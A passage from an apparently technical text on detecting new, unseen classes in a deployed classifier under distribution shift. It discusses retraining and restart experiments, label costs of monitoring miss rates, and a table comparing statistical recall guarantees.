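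They also tried restarting the system after it detected a change. It discarded the old labels and sent every item to the experts again, which brought the miss rate to zero but required a great deal of labelling. Restarting did not recover the aliens missed before the system detected the change.

Yamada and colleagues found that the miss rate temporarily exceeded the limit when the new aliens were harder to recognise than the old ones, but stayed within it when they were easier. In one test, retraining the score made the excess larger than leaving it unchanged, because retraining had specialised the score for the earlier aliens. Under content drift, the miss rate could temporarily exceed the limit each time another class starts to diverge from a known one.

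Labels can at least show that recall has fallen. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) studies how to monitor a deployed model's error on labelled data without assuming that changes are sudden or gradual. The difficulty with rare classes is again that they supply few aliens. Even an ideal test needs about 21 labelled aliens on average to detect a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 20% with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At α = 0.1%, that requires labelling about 21,000 randomly chosen items.

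### The guarantees compared

In the table, "finished collection" means items the team has already gathered, from which it draws a random sample to label.

| Guarantee | Labels needed | Rare aliens | Bursts | Gradual emergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on α in a finished collection | About 3 divided by the bound, if none is an alien | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 95% recall in a finished collection | About 59/α, with no misses | Holds, at high cost | Holds | Holds |
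| 95% recall on future aliens, fixed threshold | About 59/α, with no misses | Holds, at high cost | Needs 59 separate bursts | Holds for a prevalence ramp, fails under content drift |
| Good-Turing estimate of the chance of an unseen class | The whole sample | Holds, but the relative error can be large | Fails unless the team counts bursts or leaves out windows | Fails |
| Conformal classification with a joker | The whole training sample | Holds, but may never report a new class | Fails | Fails |
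| Human-feedback threshold with 95% recall | Every item at first, then all alarms and a share p of the rest | Holds, after a long wait | Fails | Holds for a prevalence ramp, fails temporarily under content drift |
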